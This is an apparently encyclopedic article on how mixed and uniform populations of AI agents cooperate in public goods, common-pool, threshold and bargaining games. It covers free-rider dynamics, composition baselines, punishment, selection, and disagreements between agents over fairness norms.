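# Cooperation in mixed and uniform populations of AI agents

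## What a mixed population is and how its cooperation is measured

An AI agent is a system, now usually a large language model with tools, that chooses actions over several steps in pursuit of a goal or an instruction. Many agents work among other agents, so the result for each depends partly on what the others do. In a social dilemma, each participant does better by taking more or giving less, but everyone ends up worse off if all of them do it. Researchers mostly study cooperation among AI agents by having language models play simple games of this kind and recording how much they take and give.

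*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic dilemma. Many AI assistants, each with a different user, share an online service with limited capacity. An assistant can send every request that might help its user, or it can hold back to keep the service available. If too many send freely, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants do not know one another and cannot negotiate, and they decide too fast for their users to approve each step. Similarly, crawlers competing to download training data for language models have already taken some small code-hosting websites offline.

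Suppose some users have asked their assistants to be considerate of others, some have asked for speed above all else, and the assistants run on models from several companies. This is a mixed, or heterogeneous, population, in which agents differ in the story in their prompts, their aims or their underlying models. In a uniform, or homogeneous, population, the agents are the same in the respect under study. A group of half restrained and half greedy assistants will use more of the service than a group of restrained ones. It is less obvious whether mixing has a further effect, such as making the restrained assistants greedy too, or whether the mixed group simply behaves like the average of its parts.

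### Five ways in which agents can differ

Agents in one group can differ in the story in their prompts, the goal in their instructions, the language model they run on, and the principle they use to judge whether a division is fair. Experimenters also often add a player that never cooperates.

Narrative priming means putting a story in an agent's prompt to influence its behaviour without telling it what to do. *The Power of Stories* (Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) used bedtime stories about teamwork. Willis and colleagues stated the aim more directly, with words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or "selfish" and "opportunistic", when they asked models for game strategies. A model given a story has to work out what behaviour, if any, follows from it, so a weak effect may only mean that the story was a poor instruction.

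Models act differently even when given the same plain aim. Willis and colleagues tested each strategy for a public goods game (rules below) against every possible sequence of opponents' moves over seven rounds. Under the collective wording, strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68% of the time and those from GPT-5.4 Mini 67%, but those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only 39%. Under the selfish wording, Gemini's strategies cooperated most, at 14%, compared with 8% and 9% for the other two. A result about a "cooperative majority" of Gemini agents may therefore not carry over to a majority of Claude agents.

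Models can differ in behavior without differing in aims. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round game in which a group must fill a common fund. Copies of Qwen3-235B typically paid a fair share for nine rounds, and then almost all paid nothing in the last. They skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it did not, and how often they skipped it varied widely with the wording of the prompt. This looks more like a habit tied to the round number than like greed. Such a habit can make a mixed group fail even when none of its agents is selfish.

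Agents can also disagree about what is fair. In a normative disagreement, all the agents want to cooperate, but they use different principles to choose among the cooperative outcomes. For example, two colleagues may both be ready to share a wage fund, but one wants to divide it by education and the other by seniority. Fining free riders (players who take a share and contribute little or nothing) does not resolve this disagreement, because neither colleague is trying to free ride.

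The fixed refuser is usually a script, so neither generosity nor punishment can change its behavior. Selfish language-model agents are sometimes more flexible. In a game with a shrinking resource, the selfish strategies that Willis and colleagues obtained from Claude began aggressively but seemed to become more restrained in later rounds, when the stock was probably running out. An experiment with a scripted refuser can therefore show how cooperators respond to a refuser, but not how they might influence one that can adapt.

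"Uniform" describes what the experimenter held constant across the agents, not how they then behaved. Copies of one model with the same aim may or may not behave alike. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and all the Llama agents belonged to one cooperative type, far less variety than in human populations, which include free riders. Yet the 512 collective strategies that each model wrote for Willis and colleagues' public goods game differed more from one another, on average, than response patterns drawn at random.

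### Norms, values and conventions

Much of the writing on mixed groups attributes their troubles to the lack of a shared social norm, a term that needs a definition before this explanation can be tested. A social norm is a rule of behaviour that group members follow because they expect others to follow it and to expect the same of them. *The Rules We Live By*, by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, gives a fuller definition. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to conform to it provided they believe that enough others conform and that enough others expect them to conform (and may punish them if they do not). A norm can exist without being followed, because the population follows it only where enough members hold both beliefs.

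The conditions separate a norm from a value, which an agent acts on whatever the others do. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes social norms from moral norms by the excuses people accept for breaking them. "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm, but "everyone else did it" does not excuse killing prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) makes a related distinction between what a person believes ought to happen and what that person believes others think ought to happen. Often only the second belief affects behaviour.

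*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes a convention, in the tradition of the philosopher David Lewis, as one of several workable solutions to a coordination problem. Shaking hands and bowing, for example, both work as greetings. Similarly, a group of agents can settle on any name for an object, and once it has, no agent gains by using a different one. A social norm, by contrast, typically requires a sacrifice, such as contributing something a member would rather keep. Evidence that agents can agree on a name is therefore weak evidence that they can sustain a norm of sharing.

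An AI agent with a story about sharing in its prompt has, at most, something like a value, because the agent does not learn from the story what the other agents will do or expect. Four such agents may all contribute generously in the first round without any norm between them. To find a norm, an experimenter would have to vary what the agents see of one another's conduct, or learn of one another's expectations, and check whether their contributions change. This test requires no view about the inner life of a language model, because Bicchieri allows beliefs and preferences to be dispositions, which are seen in what someone would do if circumstances changed.

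### The public goods game and two relatives

Most of the experiments use the public goods game. Each of N players receives T tokens per round and contributes some number t of them, from none to all, to a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. In the notation of Großmann and colleagues, each player's payoff for the round is

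payoff = T − t + m × (sum of all contributions) / N

With their values of T = 10 and m = 1.5, and a group of N = 4, one round can go like this if each player gives everything or nothing:

| Who contributes | Pool, before and after multiplying | Equal share | Payoff of a contributor | Payoff of a non-contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 40, then 60 | 15 | 15 | none present |
| Three of the four | 30, then 45 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 21.25 |
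| Nobody | 0 | 0 | none present | 10 |

Everyone prefers the first row to the last. But a player who is the only one to depart from the first row raises their own payoff from 15 to 21.25 and lowers each other player's by 3.75, because a contributed token becomes 1.5 tokens for the group, of which only m/N = 0.375 returns to the giver. The dilemma exists whenever m is above 1 and m/N is below 1. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), for example, has ten players and a multiplier of 3, so each token returns 0.3 to the player who gave it.

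When experimenters enlarge a group without raising m, the ratio m/N falls. Großmann and colleagues kept m at 1.5 while going from 4 players to 32, so the return on a player's own token fell from 0.375 to about 0.05. This design gives players in larger groups a stronger incentive to keep their tokens, and the effect of that incentive is hard to separate from the effect of group size itself.

In a single round, or in the last of several, a player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. In earlier rounds, giving nothing may not be the best choice, because a player's contribution may affect what others give later. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. In human groups, contributions commonly start high and decline over the rounds.

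In the common-pool game, players take from a shared resource instead of giving to one. In Willis and colleagues' version, each player chooses restrained or intensive extraction from a stock such as a forest. What remains then grows back, up to a ceiling, and grows faster relative to its size when the stock is low. The stock never shrinks if all players show restraint, but a single round in which they all extract intensively destroys it permanently. Earlier choices therefore affect later rounds, unlike in the public goods game, where players start every round with new tokens.

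In the threshold game, also known as the collective-risk game, contributions help only if their total reaches a target, and anything beyond the target is wasted. Huynh and colleagues gave six players 40 units each and let them pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 units, the players kept what they had left. If it fell short, a catastrophe wiped out all their savings with a fixed probability. The players meet the target exactly if each pays 2 units every round.

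### The collaboration score and the composition baseline

Großmann and colleagues summarise a public goods game by its collaboration score, which is the tokens contributed over all rounds as a fraction of the maximum possible. Four players who each give 5 of their 10 tokens every round score 0.5. In this game the score also determines the group's earnings. With T = 10 and m = 1.5, the average payoff per player per round is 10 + 5 × score, regardless of who contributed.

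Other measures have similar names but differ considerably. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports a "cooperation rate" that counts any contribution above zero as cooperation. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 100% and gave 10 of 20 tokens on average, while groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 96% and gave 12. The collaboration score reverses the order, with 0.5 for Claude and 0.6 for Gemini.

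A mixed group should be compared with its composition baseline, which is what the group would produce if every member behaved as it does among its own kind. Suppose there are two types of agent, and each agent has 10 tokens. Among their own kind, givers contribute 8 tokens and keepers contribute 2, so the uniform groups score 0.8 and 0.2. If two givers and two keepers form a group and behave as before, they contribute 8 + 8 + 2 + 2 = 20 of a possible 40 tokens, which gives a baseline of 0.5. The best uniform group is the wrong comparison because the mixed group scores well below the uniform givers even when no norm has failed.

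The interaction effect is the mixed group's score minus its baseline. If the givers cut back to 5 tokens when grouped with keepers, the score drops to 0.35 and the effect is −0.15. If the keepers instead rise to 6, the score is 0.7 and the effect is +0.2. Only a nonzero effect shows that mixing itself changed cooperation. A negative effect does not necessarily mean that a norm broke down, because givers who contribute only if others do, and stop when others don't, are behaving as we would expect from Bicchieri's definition.

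A fair comparison needs uniform groups of the same size, playing the same number of rounds. A study that runs only mixed groups has no baseline. When Großmann and colleagues added to three ordinary agents a fourth player that always gave zero, they computed the score over the original three alone. The fourth player's zeros therefore did not lower the score, and a fall below the uniform group's level reflected a change in what the other three gave. Dividing by four would have cut the score by a quarter even if those three had given as much as before.

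In threshold games, the baseline for a mixed group should come from averaging contributions, not success rates. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached Huynh and colleagues' target every time, and groups of six Qwen3-235B agents reached it in 2% of games. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in 11 of 30 games. With five agents contributing their typical 20 units and one contributing 18, the total is 118, two short of the target, so these groups should nearly always fail. If anything, they did better than this baseline. A weighted average of the success rates would give a baseline of about 84% and wrongly suggest that mixing did serious damage. Huynh and colleagues also calculate that changing Qwen's last-round contributions of zero to 2, and leaving every other move as it was, would have brought 92% of the failed mixed groups containing Qwen to the target.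 They describe this as arithmetic, not as a tested remedy.

### Group total, individual payoff and survival

Studies of mixed groups report at least three outcomes as cooperation: the group's total earnings, the earnings of each type of agent, and whether the cooperation lasts.

A group's total payoff rises with contributions in the public goods game, but not in every game. In Huynh and colleagues' threshold game, groups of the model Grok 4.20 met the target every time but kept contributing long after they had met it. They ended with an expected 5 units per player, compared with 20 for Gemini's groups, which also met the target every time.

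Individual payoffs can move in the opposite direction from the total. In the invented group above, each keeper earns 15.5 tokens and each giver 9.5, although givers among themselves would earn 14 and keepers 11. The givers are now worse off than if nobody had contributed, and again no one has changed behaviour. All members receive the same share of the pool, so whoever contributes less earns more by the difference. Huynh and colleagues prove a close analogue for their threshold game, where the lower contributor has the higher expected payoff unless the catastrophe is certain to follow a missed target. Once it is clear that the selfish agents in a mixed group gave less, their higher earnings follow almost directly from the rules and are not evidence that the cooperators stopped cooperating. Großmann and colleagues report collaboration scores for their uniform groups and payoffs per story for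 their mixed ones, and the two cannot be compared without conversion.

Neither sort of earnings measures whether cooperation lasts. In Willis and colleagues' 20-round common-pool game, agents earn the highest possible total by holding back for the first 19 rounds and then all extracting intensively in the last, which leaves no stock. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) measures survival time instead, and compares populations of altruistic agents, selfish agents and an even mix of the two. The altruistic populations did best in a harsh environment, but in a rich one some of them harvested too little and starved.

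## How a self-interested minority can undo cooperation

A few self-interested agents can take from the others without changing how anyone behaves. They can also lead the others to give less, or earn so much that other agents copy them and the minority grows. The interaction effect is negative only if the others give less. Theorists worked out most of this for simple fixed rules. The main results follow from the four-player game described above, in which each player has 10 tokens and the multiplier is 1.5.

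### Exploitation

Because all members receive the same share of the pool, the payoffs of any two of them, A and B, differ only by what they kept:

payoff of A − payoff of B = tokens A kept − tokens B kept

The lowest contributor always earns the most in the group, regardless of the multiplier, the size of the group or how the other members behave. This is true even when the whole group does badly.

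Contributors' earnings depend on the number of free riders. With one free rider among four players, each contributor earns 11.25 tokens, slightly more than the 10 each player would have if nobody contributed. With two free riders, the pool of 20 tokens grows to 30 and each player receives 7.5. Contributors end with only that 7.5, while free riders also keep their original 10 and end with 17.5. The group still earns 50 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed, but the two free riders together gain 15 and the two contributors together lose 5.

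In a group of any size, contributors do better than under universal defection only if more than 1/m of the group contributes, which here means more than two-thirds. In a group of 32, contributors still do better with ten free riders, but not with eleven.

A group falls below its composition baseline only if its contributors react to being exploited. Contributors who give regardless of what others do can be exploited indefinitely without pushing the group below that baseline.

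### Unravelling

Conditional cooperators adjust to what others give. Suppose each one gives 10 tokens in the first round and then matches the other players' average contribution from the previous round. Four such players give 10 tokens each in every round. If a permanent free rider replaces one of them, each remaining player sees two contributions equal to its own and one of zero, so it next gives two-thirds as much. Over five rounds, each conditional cooperator gives 10, 6.7, 4.4, 3.0 and 2.0 tokens.

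The three conditional cooperators have given 52% of their maximum, but they would have given all of it in a group made up only of conditional cooperators. Including the free rider, who gave nothing, the group scores 0.39 against a baseline of 0.75, an interaction effect of −0.36.

In a group of 32 with one free rider, the conditional cooperators' contributions shrink by only 1/31 per round, and they give 94% of their maximum over five rounds. The decline is slow mainly because free riders are a small share of the group, not because the group is large. With eight free riders in 32, the same share as one in four, the figure drops to 60%. It is lower still, at 52%, in a group of four with one free rider, because players leave themselves out of the average and the free rider is therefore a third of what each cooperator sees. An experiment that puts one free rider into groups of 4 and then of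 32 is therefore mostly testing the effect of reducing the free riders' share. Even one free rider in 32 eventually erodes cooperation, since contributions halve about every 21 rounds, but a five-round experiment would barely detect the decline.

The matching rule matters as much as the share of free riders. The table shows how much three players give over five rounds when grouped with one permanent free rider, under four matching rules.

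| Rule of the three players | Contribution of each, by round | Share of their maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Always give 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100% |
| Give 10 if at least two others gave last time | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100% |
| Match the average of the others | 10, 6.7, 4.4, 3.0, 2.0 | 52% |
| Give 10 only if all three others gave last time | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20% |

Players following any of these rules would score 100% in a uniform group, so an experimenter who ran only uniform groups could not tell the rules apart. Choi and Huhh (2021) build their analysis on this point in *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*.

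Under the tolerant rule in the second row, one free rider has no effect on what the others give. If a second free rider joins, each of the two remaining players sees only one other contributor and stops contributing after the first round, which ends cooperation altogether.

Adding an unconditional cooperator to a group of matching players has a different effect. With one free rider, one player who always gives 10 and two who match the average, the matching players drift down to 5 tokens and stay there. In a group of any size, they settle at

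10 × unconditional cooperators / (unconditional cooperators + free riders)

The matching players thus end up following the players who never change, however few there are. Once contributions have settled in the group of four, the unconditional cooperator earns 7.5 tokens per round, less than it would if nobody gave, while the matching players earn 12.5 and the free rider 17.5.

### Selection within and between groups

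So far the number of free riders has stayed constant. Evolutionary game theorists study what happens when players compare earnings and tend to copy those who earn more. Among AI agents, this could mean users switching to whichever model or instruction worked better for someone else.

Within a group, free riders earn more than contributors, but groups with many contributors earn more than groups with few. Suppose one group of four has three contributors and another has one. The first group averages 13.75 tokens per player and the second 11.25. Yet across both groups the contributors average 9.4 and the free riders 15.6, so anyone who copies the higher earners will copy the free riders. If all four contributors are instead in one group and all four free riders in the other, the contributors each earn 15 and the free riders 10, so anyone who copies the higher earners will copy the contributors.

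When groups form at random, the free riders always come out ahead in this game. A contributor gets back only m/N of each token it gives, so giving all 10 costs it 6.25 tokens in a group of four and 9.5 in a group of 32. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) gives the exact gap for a population of P players, randomly sorted into groups of N, in which contributors give T tokens each:

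gap in favour of free riders = T × [1 − m(P − N) / (N(P − 1))]

This formula does not include the number of contributors, so unconditional contributors are at the same disadvantage whether they make up 1% of the population or 99%. There is no critical mass beyond which contributing unconditionally becomes advantageous.

If the whole population is a single group (P = N), the gap is the full 10 tokens. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) explains that contributors can normally offset some of their losses in mixed groups by meeting in groups of their own, which is impossible when there is only one group.

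Such groups form by chance far more often when they are small. If half the population contributes, a contributor in a group of four has a one in eight chance that the other three members all contribute too. In a group of 32, the chance is about one in two billion. Large random groups have similar proportions of contributors, so differences between groups hardly offset the differences within them.

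In the one-round game, chance alone does not save contributors even in groups of 4, where the gap is still 6.25 tokens. Small groups can protect cooperation when players also react to one another over many rounds, because a free rider then soon spoils cooperation in its own group. This probably helps explain why Willis and colleagues found that much more cooperation survived in groups of 4 than in groups of 64 when they simulated imitation among strategies written by language models.

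Sorting players by kind can make contributing pay when random grouping does not. Suppose a fixed fraction of each player's companions are certain to be of its own kind, and the rest are random. Contributing then pays if that fraction exceeds (N/m − 1)/(N − 1). This threshold is 56% in groups of four and 66% in groups of 32, so group size makes little difference with this kind of sorting.

Even when cooperators are grouped together, their groups can lose their advantage. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, point out that models of group selection generally let every group compete equally with every other. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, and cooperative groups are near one another, each faces rivals as strong as itself, and much of the benefit of cooperating disappears.

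Large groups are not always worse for cooperation. In the simulations of *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011), where players occupied fixed places on a grid, clusters of cooperators in very large groups could outcompete defectors even with a low multiplier. But as defectors became rare, their earnings rose until they could invade the clusters again.

In the threshold game, a low contributor can lower its own payoff by making the group miss its target. Huynh and colleagues took the payoffs from real games between pairs of language models and simulated imitation among the five models. In a population of six agents, all playing at one table, selection most favored Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its tablemates. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups met the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

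In a population of 30, at moderate and high risk, imitation instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its fair share. The switch occurred once the population reached only seven or eight agents. An agent that earns more than the others in its group may still earn less than agents in groups that met the target, and a larger population includes such groups for comparison. The winners changed when Huynh and colleagues made selection weak or removed one of the models, so the result is better evidence of the effect of population size than of which model would prevail.

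### Repetition, reputation, punishment and choice of partner

Repeating the game does not change the payoff difference within each round, but it can limit how long a free rider profits. Against three matching players, a free rider's total lead over each of them can never exceed 30 tokens, because their contributions shrink by a third every round. The same decline that ruins the group therefore limits the free rider's gains. In a group of 32, contributions fall far more slowly, and the limit is 310 tokens. Always giving nothing earns more than always giving 10 in games of up to six rounds with three matching partners, and in games of up to 84 rounds with 31.

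Simulations of selection give similar results. In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) studied a rule much like the matching rule, in which a player contributes with a probability equal to the fraction of the others who contributed in the previous round. They also studied a more generous version that forgives some defection. With a multiplier of 2, the generous version was the most common rule in groups of fewer than six, but selfish rules took over in larger groups.

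They then fixed the rule of one player and let its partners adapt. In small groups, a reciprocator could lead its partners to cooperate, but in groups of eight it had little influence. An unconditional cooperator tended to make its partners selfish at any group size, since they lost nothing by exploiting it.

Longer memories help somewhat. Stewart and Plotkin (2016) found in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* that players who remember more rounds have more ways to keep cooperation stable, especially in small groups.

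A rule with no tolerance avoids the slow response of large groups. If everyone stops giving as soon as anyone fails to give, a free rider gets only one good round. Under the condition Choi and Huhh derive, free riding then brings no gain if the chance of another round is above 56% in a group of four, or 66% in a group of 32. (These are the same figures as for sorting, because both measure how often a player gets back what it gives.) But a single mistake also ends cooperation. If each player fails to contribute by mistake 1% of the time, cooperation lasts about 25 rounds on average in a group of four and fewer than four rounds in a group of 32.

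Tolerance can bring back free riders. While nobody defects, tolerant and intolerant players earn the same, so tolerant players can spread by chance until there are enough of them for free riders to profit. Choi and Huhh show that occasional mistakes can prevent this. In an intolerant population, the others stop giving after a mistake, so a tolerant player who keeps giving loses tokens and is selected against. In a tolerant population, a free rider takes up all the defection the group will tolerate, so the next mistake ends both cooperation and the free rider's income. Both results require a high enough chance of further rounds.

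Reputation can sustain cooperation even when the same players do not meet again. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, showed that selection can favour helping those who have helped others. In a public goods game, however, nobody can deny a single member its share of the pool, so a bad reputation does not harm a free rider unless the others can withhold something else, such as help outside the game. If they can, they can respond without cutting their contributions, and cooperation need not start to unravel. A loss of more than 6.25 tokens per round would also cancel the free rider's advantage under selection in random groups of four. Reputations are harder to maintain in large groups because the effort of keeping track of everyone rises steeply with size, according to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*.

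Punishment has a similar advantage over giving less. *When Punishment Pays* points out that a player who withdraws its contribution hurts everyone in the group, including cooperators, while a fine hurts only the free rider. In the four-player game, a fine above 6.25 tokens makes contributing the better choice for a self-interested player, and a fine above 10 leaves the free rider earning less than the contributors. In a group of 32, the fine must exceed 9.5 tokens to make contributing the better choice.

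Punishing others lowers the punisher's own payoff, so selection favors contributors who leave it to someone else. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) note in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that people punish non-cooperators at a loss to themselves even in one-off encounters, although existing models suggested that such altruism is stable only in small groups.

The burden of punishing may be smaller than this suggests. When free riders are rare, punishers have little to do, whereas contributors give up the same amount every round. Every member also doesn't have to punish every offence. In the simulations of *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, players punished with some probability instead of always or never. In groups of 25, if each player had a 10% chance of punishing a given free rider, the chance that at least one would do so was about 90%, and this sustained a cooperation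 rate near 95%.

Partner choice affects selection most directly, because it separates cooperators from defectors in a way that random grouping does not. In *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity*, simulated players could change whom they were linked to. Defectors beat unconditional cooperators in most of the networks, but cooperators came to make up more than half of the population when they linked mostly to one another. This sorting also reduces exploitation, since free riders increasingly meet only one another, and conditional cooperators, who match what others give, meet fewer partners who contribute nothing.

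The freedom to leave is less effective on its own. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes models where players can sit out the game for a small, safe income. Defectors displace cooperators, non-participants displace defectors, and then cooperators return. On average, players earn no more than if everyone had stayed out. In *Benefits of tolerance in public goods games*, Szolnoki and Chen (2015) found that adding players who tolerate some defectors before leaving could preserve cooperation in harsh conditions and raise average earnings well above the income from staying out, both in random groups and in populations where players meet only their neighbours.

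### What the models assume about agents

All of these results depend on agents responding to their partners or payoffs in a regular way, which language models do not reliably do. Huynh and colleagues placed each of five models in the threshold game with five scripted partners who never contributed anything. Qwen3-235B contributed about 30 of its 40 units, more than the 18 it typically contributed when its partners were the same model. Cooperation in a group of such agents would not collapse, but a free rider could exploit the group indefinitely.

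Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna cut their contributions from about 20 units to 8 or 9, which looks more like conditional cooperation. But they may have stopped contributing because the target was out of reach rather than because their partners had given nothing. The public goods game has no target, so the result may not apply to it.

We also cannot assume that language models respond to incentives. Most of the five models paid about the same at every level of risk above zero, and a model played the response that earned it the most in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners. When there was no risk and contributing was a pure loss, most models did pay less if told that only their own payoff mattered. But if a model's prompt does not tell it to care about its earnings, a fine that would make a calculating free rider contribute may have little effect on it, and so may the gain from free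 riding.

Agents may also copy strategies less faithfully than the theory requires. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language-model agents played a donation game over ten generations. The top-earning half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. But the rewriting may itself have pushed strategies in one direction, regardless of which had earned more. Separating this effect from selection requires a control condition in which survival does not depend on earnings.

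With deployed agents, users and companies do most of the copying. Willis and colleagues note that their imitation model leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any preference unrelated to payoff, all of which could slow the spread of a selfish but profitable agent. But change could also be much faster than in the theory, where players usually switch one at a time. A company that updates a model can change every agent built on it at once, so a small minority of free riders could become a large one without earning more than anyone else.

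## Cooperative agents that disagree about what is fair

Cooperation can fail even when no agent is selfish or free rides. Suppose two agents run a shared project, and each must pick one of two plans. Plan X gives the first agent 6 points and the second 2, while Plan Y gives each agent 3. If they pick different plans, both get nothing.

Cooperative agents that disagree about what is fair face a bargaining problem, a game with at least two good ways to cooperate that the players rank differently. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other.

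An agent needs a welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for the group, to choose between the plans on behalf of the pair. The utilitarian rule ranks plans by their total payoff, so X comes first, with 8 points to Y's 6. The egalitarian rule ranks plans by their lowest individual payoff, so Y comes first, with 3 points to X's 2.

| Pair | Plans chosen | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two utilitarians | X and X | 6 and 2 | 8 |
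| Two egalitarians | Y and Y | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| One of each, both insisting | X and Y | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The uniform pairs average 7 points, while the mixed pair scores zero, 7 points below this composition baseline. Both agents in the mixed pair behave exactly as they do with their own kind, so a baseline built from their behaviour, as in the public goods game, would also be zero and would hide the failure. The useful baseline for bargaining problems is therefore the average result of the uniform pairs.

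If the first agent is the utilitarian, each agent insists on the plan that pays it more, and its principle may look like a cover for self-interest. But if the first agent is the egalitarian, each insists on the plan that pays it less, and they still get nothing. Being willing to give way does not solve the problem either, because if both agents give way at once, they mismatch again.

### When fair-minded agents can disagree

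*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) uses three small games to show where disagreements arise about what is fair. In each game, two people want to go to the same concert and get nothing if they go to different ones.

| Game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Symmetric bargaining | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
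| Asymmetric bargaining | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

In the first game, the players have nothing to disagree about. In the second, they want different concerts, but every impartial welfare function (one that ignores which player is which) selects the same solution, a fair coin toss that both can see. In the third, different impartial welfare functions select different solutions. The utilitarian rule selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, and a rule named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies the players' payoffs, selects the coin toss. The product is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 for the coin toss and 4 for either concert.

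Impartiality still rules out some demands. Consider a game where one outcome gives the two players payoffs of 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. The second player may prefer the second outcome, but no impartial welfare function ranks it higher, so an agent that holds out for it is just being selfish.

No rule is obviously the correct one for everyone to adopt, either. None of the four welfare functions that Stastny and colleagues compare has all five properties that economists have proposed for such rules. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules, for example, depend on the units in which each player's payoff is measured. Doubling the second agent's payoffs in the two-plan game turns X into (6, 4) and Y into (3, 6), and the egalitarian rule then favours X instead of Y. Two egalitarian agents that use different scales could therefore fail in the same way as an egalitarian and a utilitarian.

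### When each side sees the other as the defector

Punishment can sustain cooperation against free riders, but only if the agents agree on what counts as defection. A utilitarian thinks a partner that picks Y is wasting 2 points of the group's total, while an egalitarian thinks a partner that picks X is leaving someone worse off than necessary. Suppose that after a mismatch each agent can give up 1 point to take 2 from a partner it considers a defector. Both do so, and each ends the round with −3 instead of 0. Feuds over norms among people can start the same way.

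Stastny and colleagues prove that such a breakdown can be permanent in a repeated game. Each of two agents can follow a policy that is optimal under its own welfare function and punishes any departure as harshly as possible. Agents that share a welfare function never punish each other, so testing uniform pairs would not reveal the problem. In a mixed pair, one agent eventually departs from what the other considers right, the other punishes it, and the first punishes back. From then on, each earns no more than it could guarantee itself against a partner trying to minimize its payoff.

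### Learning agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested the idea in four two-player games, using small reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Two of the games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, are social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, agents on a grid earn 1 point for taking any coin but lose 2 when the other agent takes a coin of their colour.

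The other two, a repeated version of the third concert game and a Coin Game with two kinds of coin, are asymmetric bargaining problems. In the Coin Game, both agents must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one gains more from it than the other. An agent can collect by itself a disagreement coin of its own colour. Always collecting the cooperation coin gives the highest total reward, but a rule that takes inequality into account lets the agent that gains less occasionally take a disagreement coin.

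They used two learning algorithms. The first, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), adjusts an agent's policy to account for how the change will affect what its partner learns next, and has no explicit welfare function. The second, a variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward. It switches to punishment when it detects defection. They ran this algorithm with a utilitarian welfare function and an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty from the total reward when one agent's recent rewards exceed the other's.

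Agents that had trained separately, as agents from two companies might have, typically cooperated when paired in the two social dilemmas. In the bargaining problems, separately trained pairs with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different welfare functions did much worse.

The table shows the results for tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining version of the Coin Game. A score of 1 means the outcome was the best possible under at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 means cooperation broke down. The last row and column are for agents, described below, that accept either welfare function.

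| Agent in the first role | Utilitarian partner | Inequity-averse partner | Partner that accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two uniform pairs average about 0.89. One mixed pair scores 0.12 but reaches 0.92 with the roles reversed, so a difference in norms does not always lower the score. A likely explanation is that an inequity-averse agent in the less favoured role sometimes takes a coin for itself, and a utilitarian partner punishes this as defection. In the favoured role, the same agent only allows its partner to take such coins, which a utilitarian partner never does, so the two do not clash.

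LOLA agents can learn different norms without anyone choosing those norms. In the repeated concert game, separate runs of the same algorithm settled on different concerts, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate when paired.

This is an early result, and its numbers should not be applied to today's agents. The agents were small, met in pairs, and had full knowledge of each other's rewards. In the concert game, Stastny and colleagues also discarded tit-for-tat runs that trained on the utilitarian rule but learned the egalitarian outcome, which kept the two types distinct. The damage was smaller where the types were less distinct. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, and pairs labelled as having different norms did little worse than the others.

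### Adapting to a partner's norm

A norm-adaptive policy can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Stastny and colleagues built one by giving the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether another welfare function in the set would explain it. If so, the agent picks again at random from the set. Otherwise, it punishes the partner.

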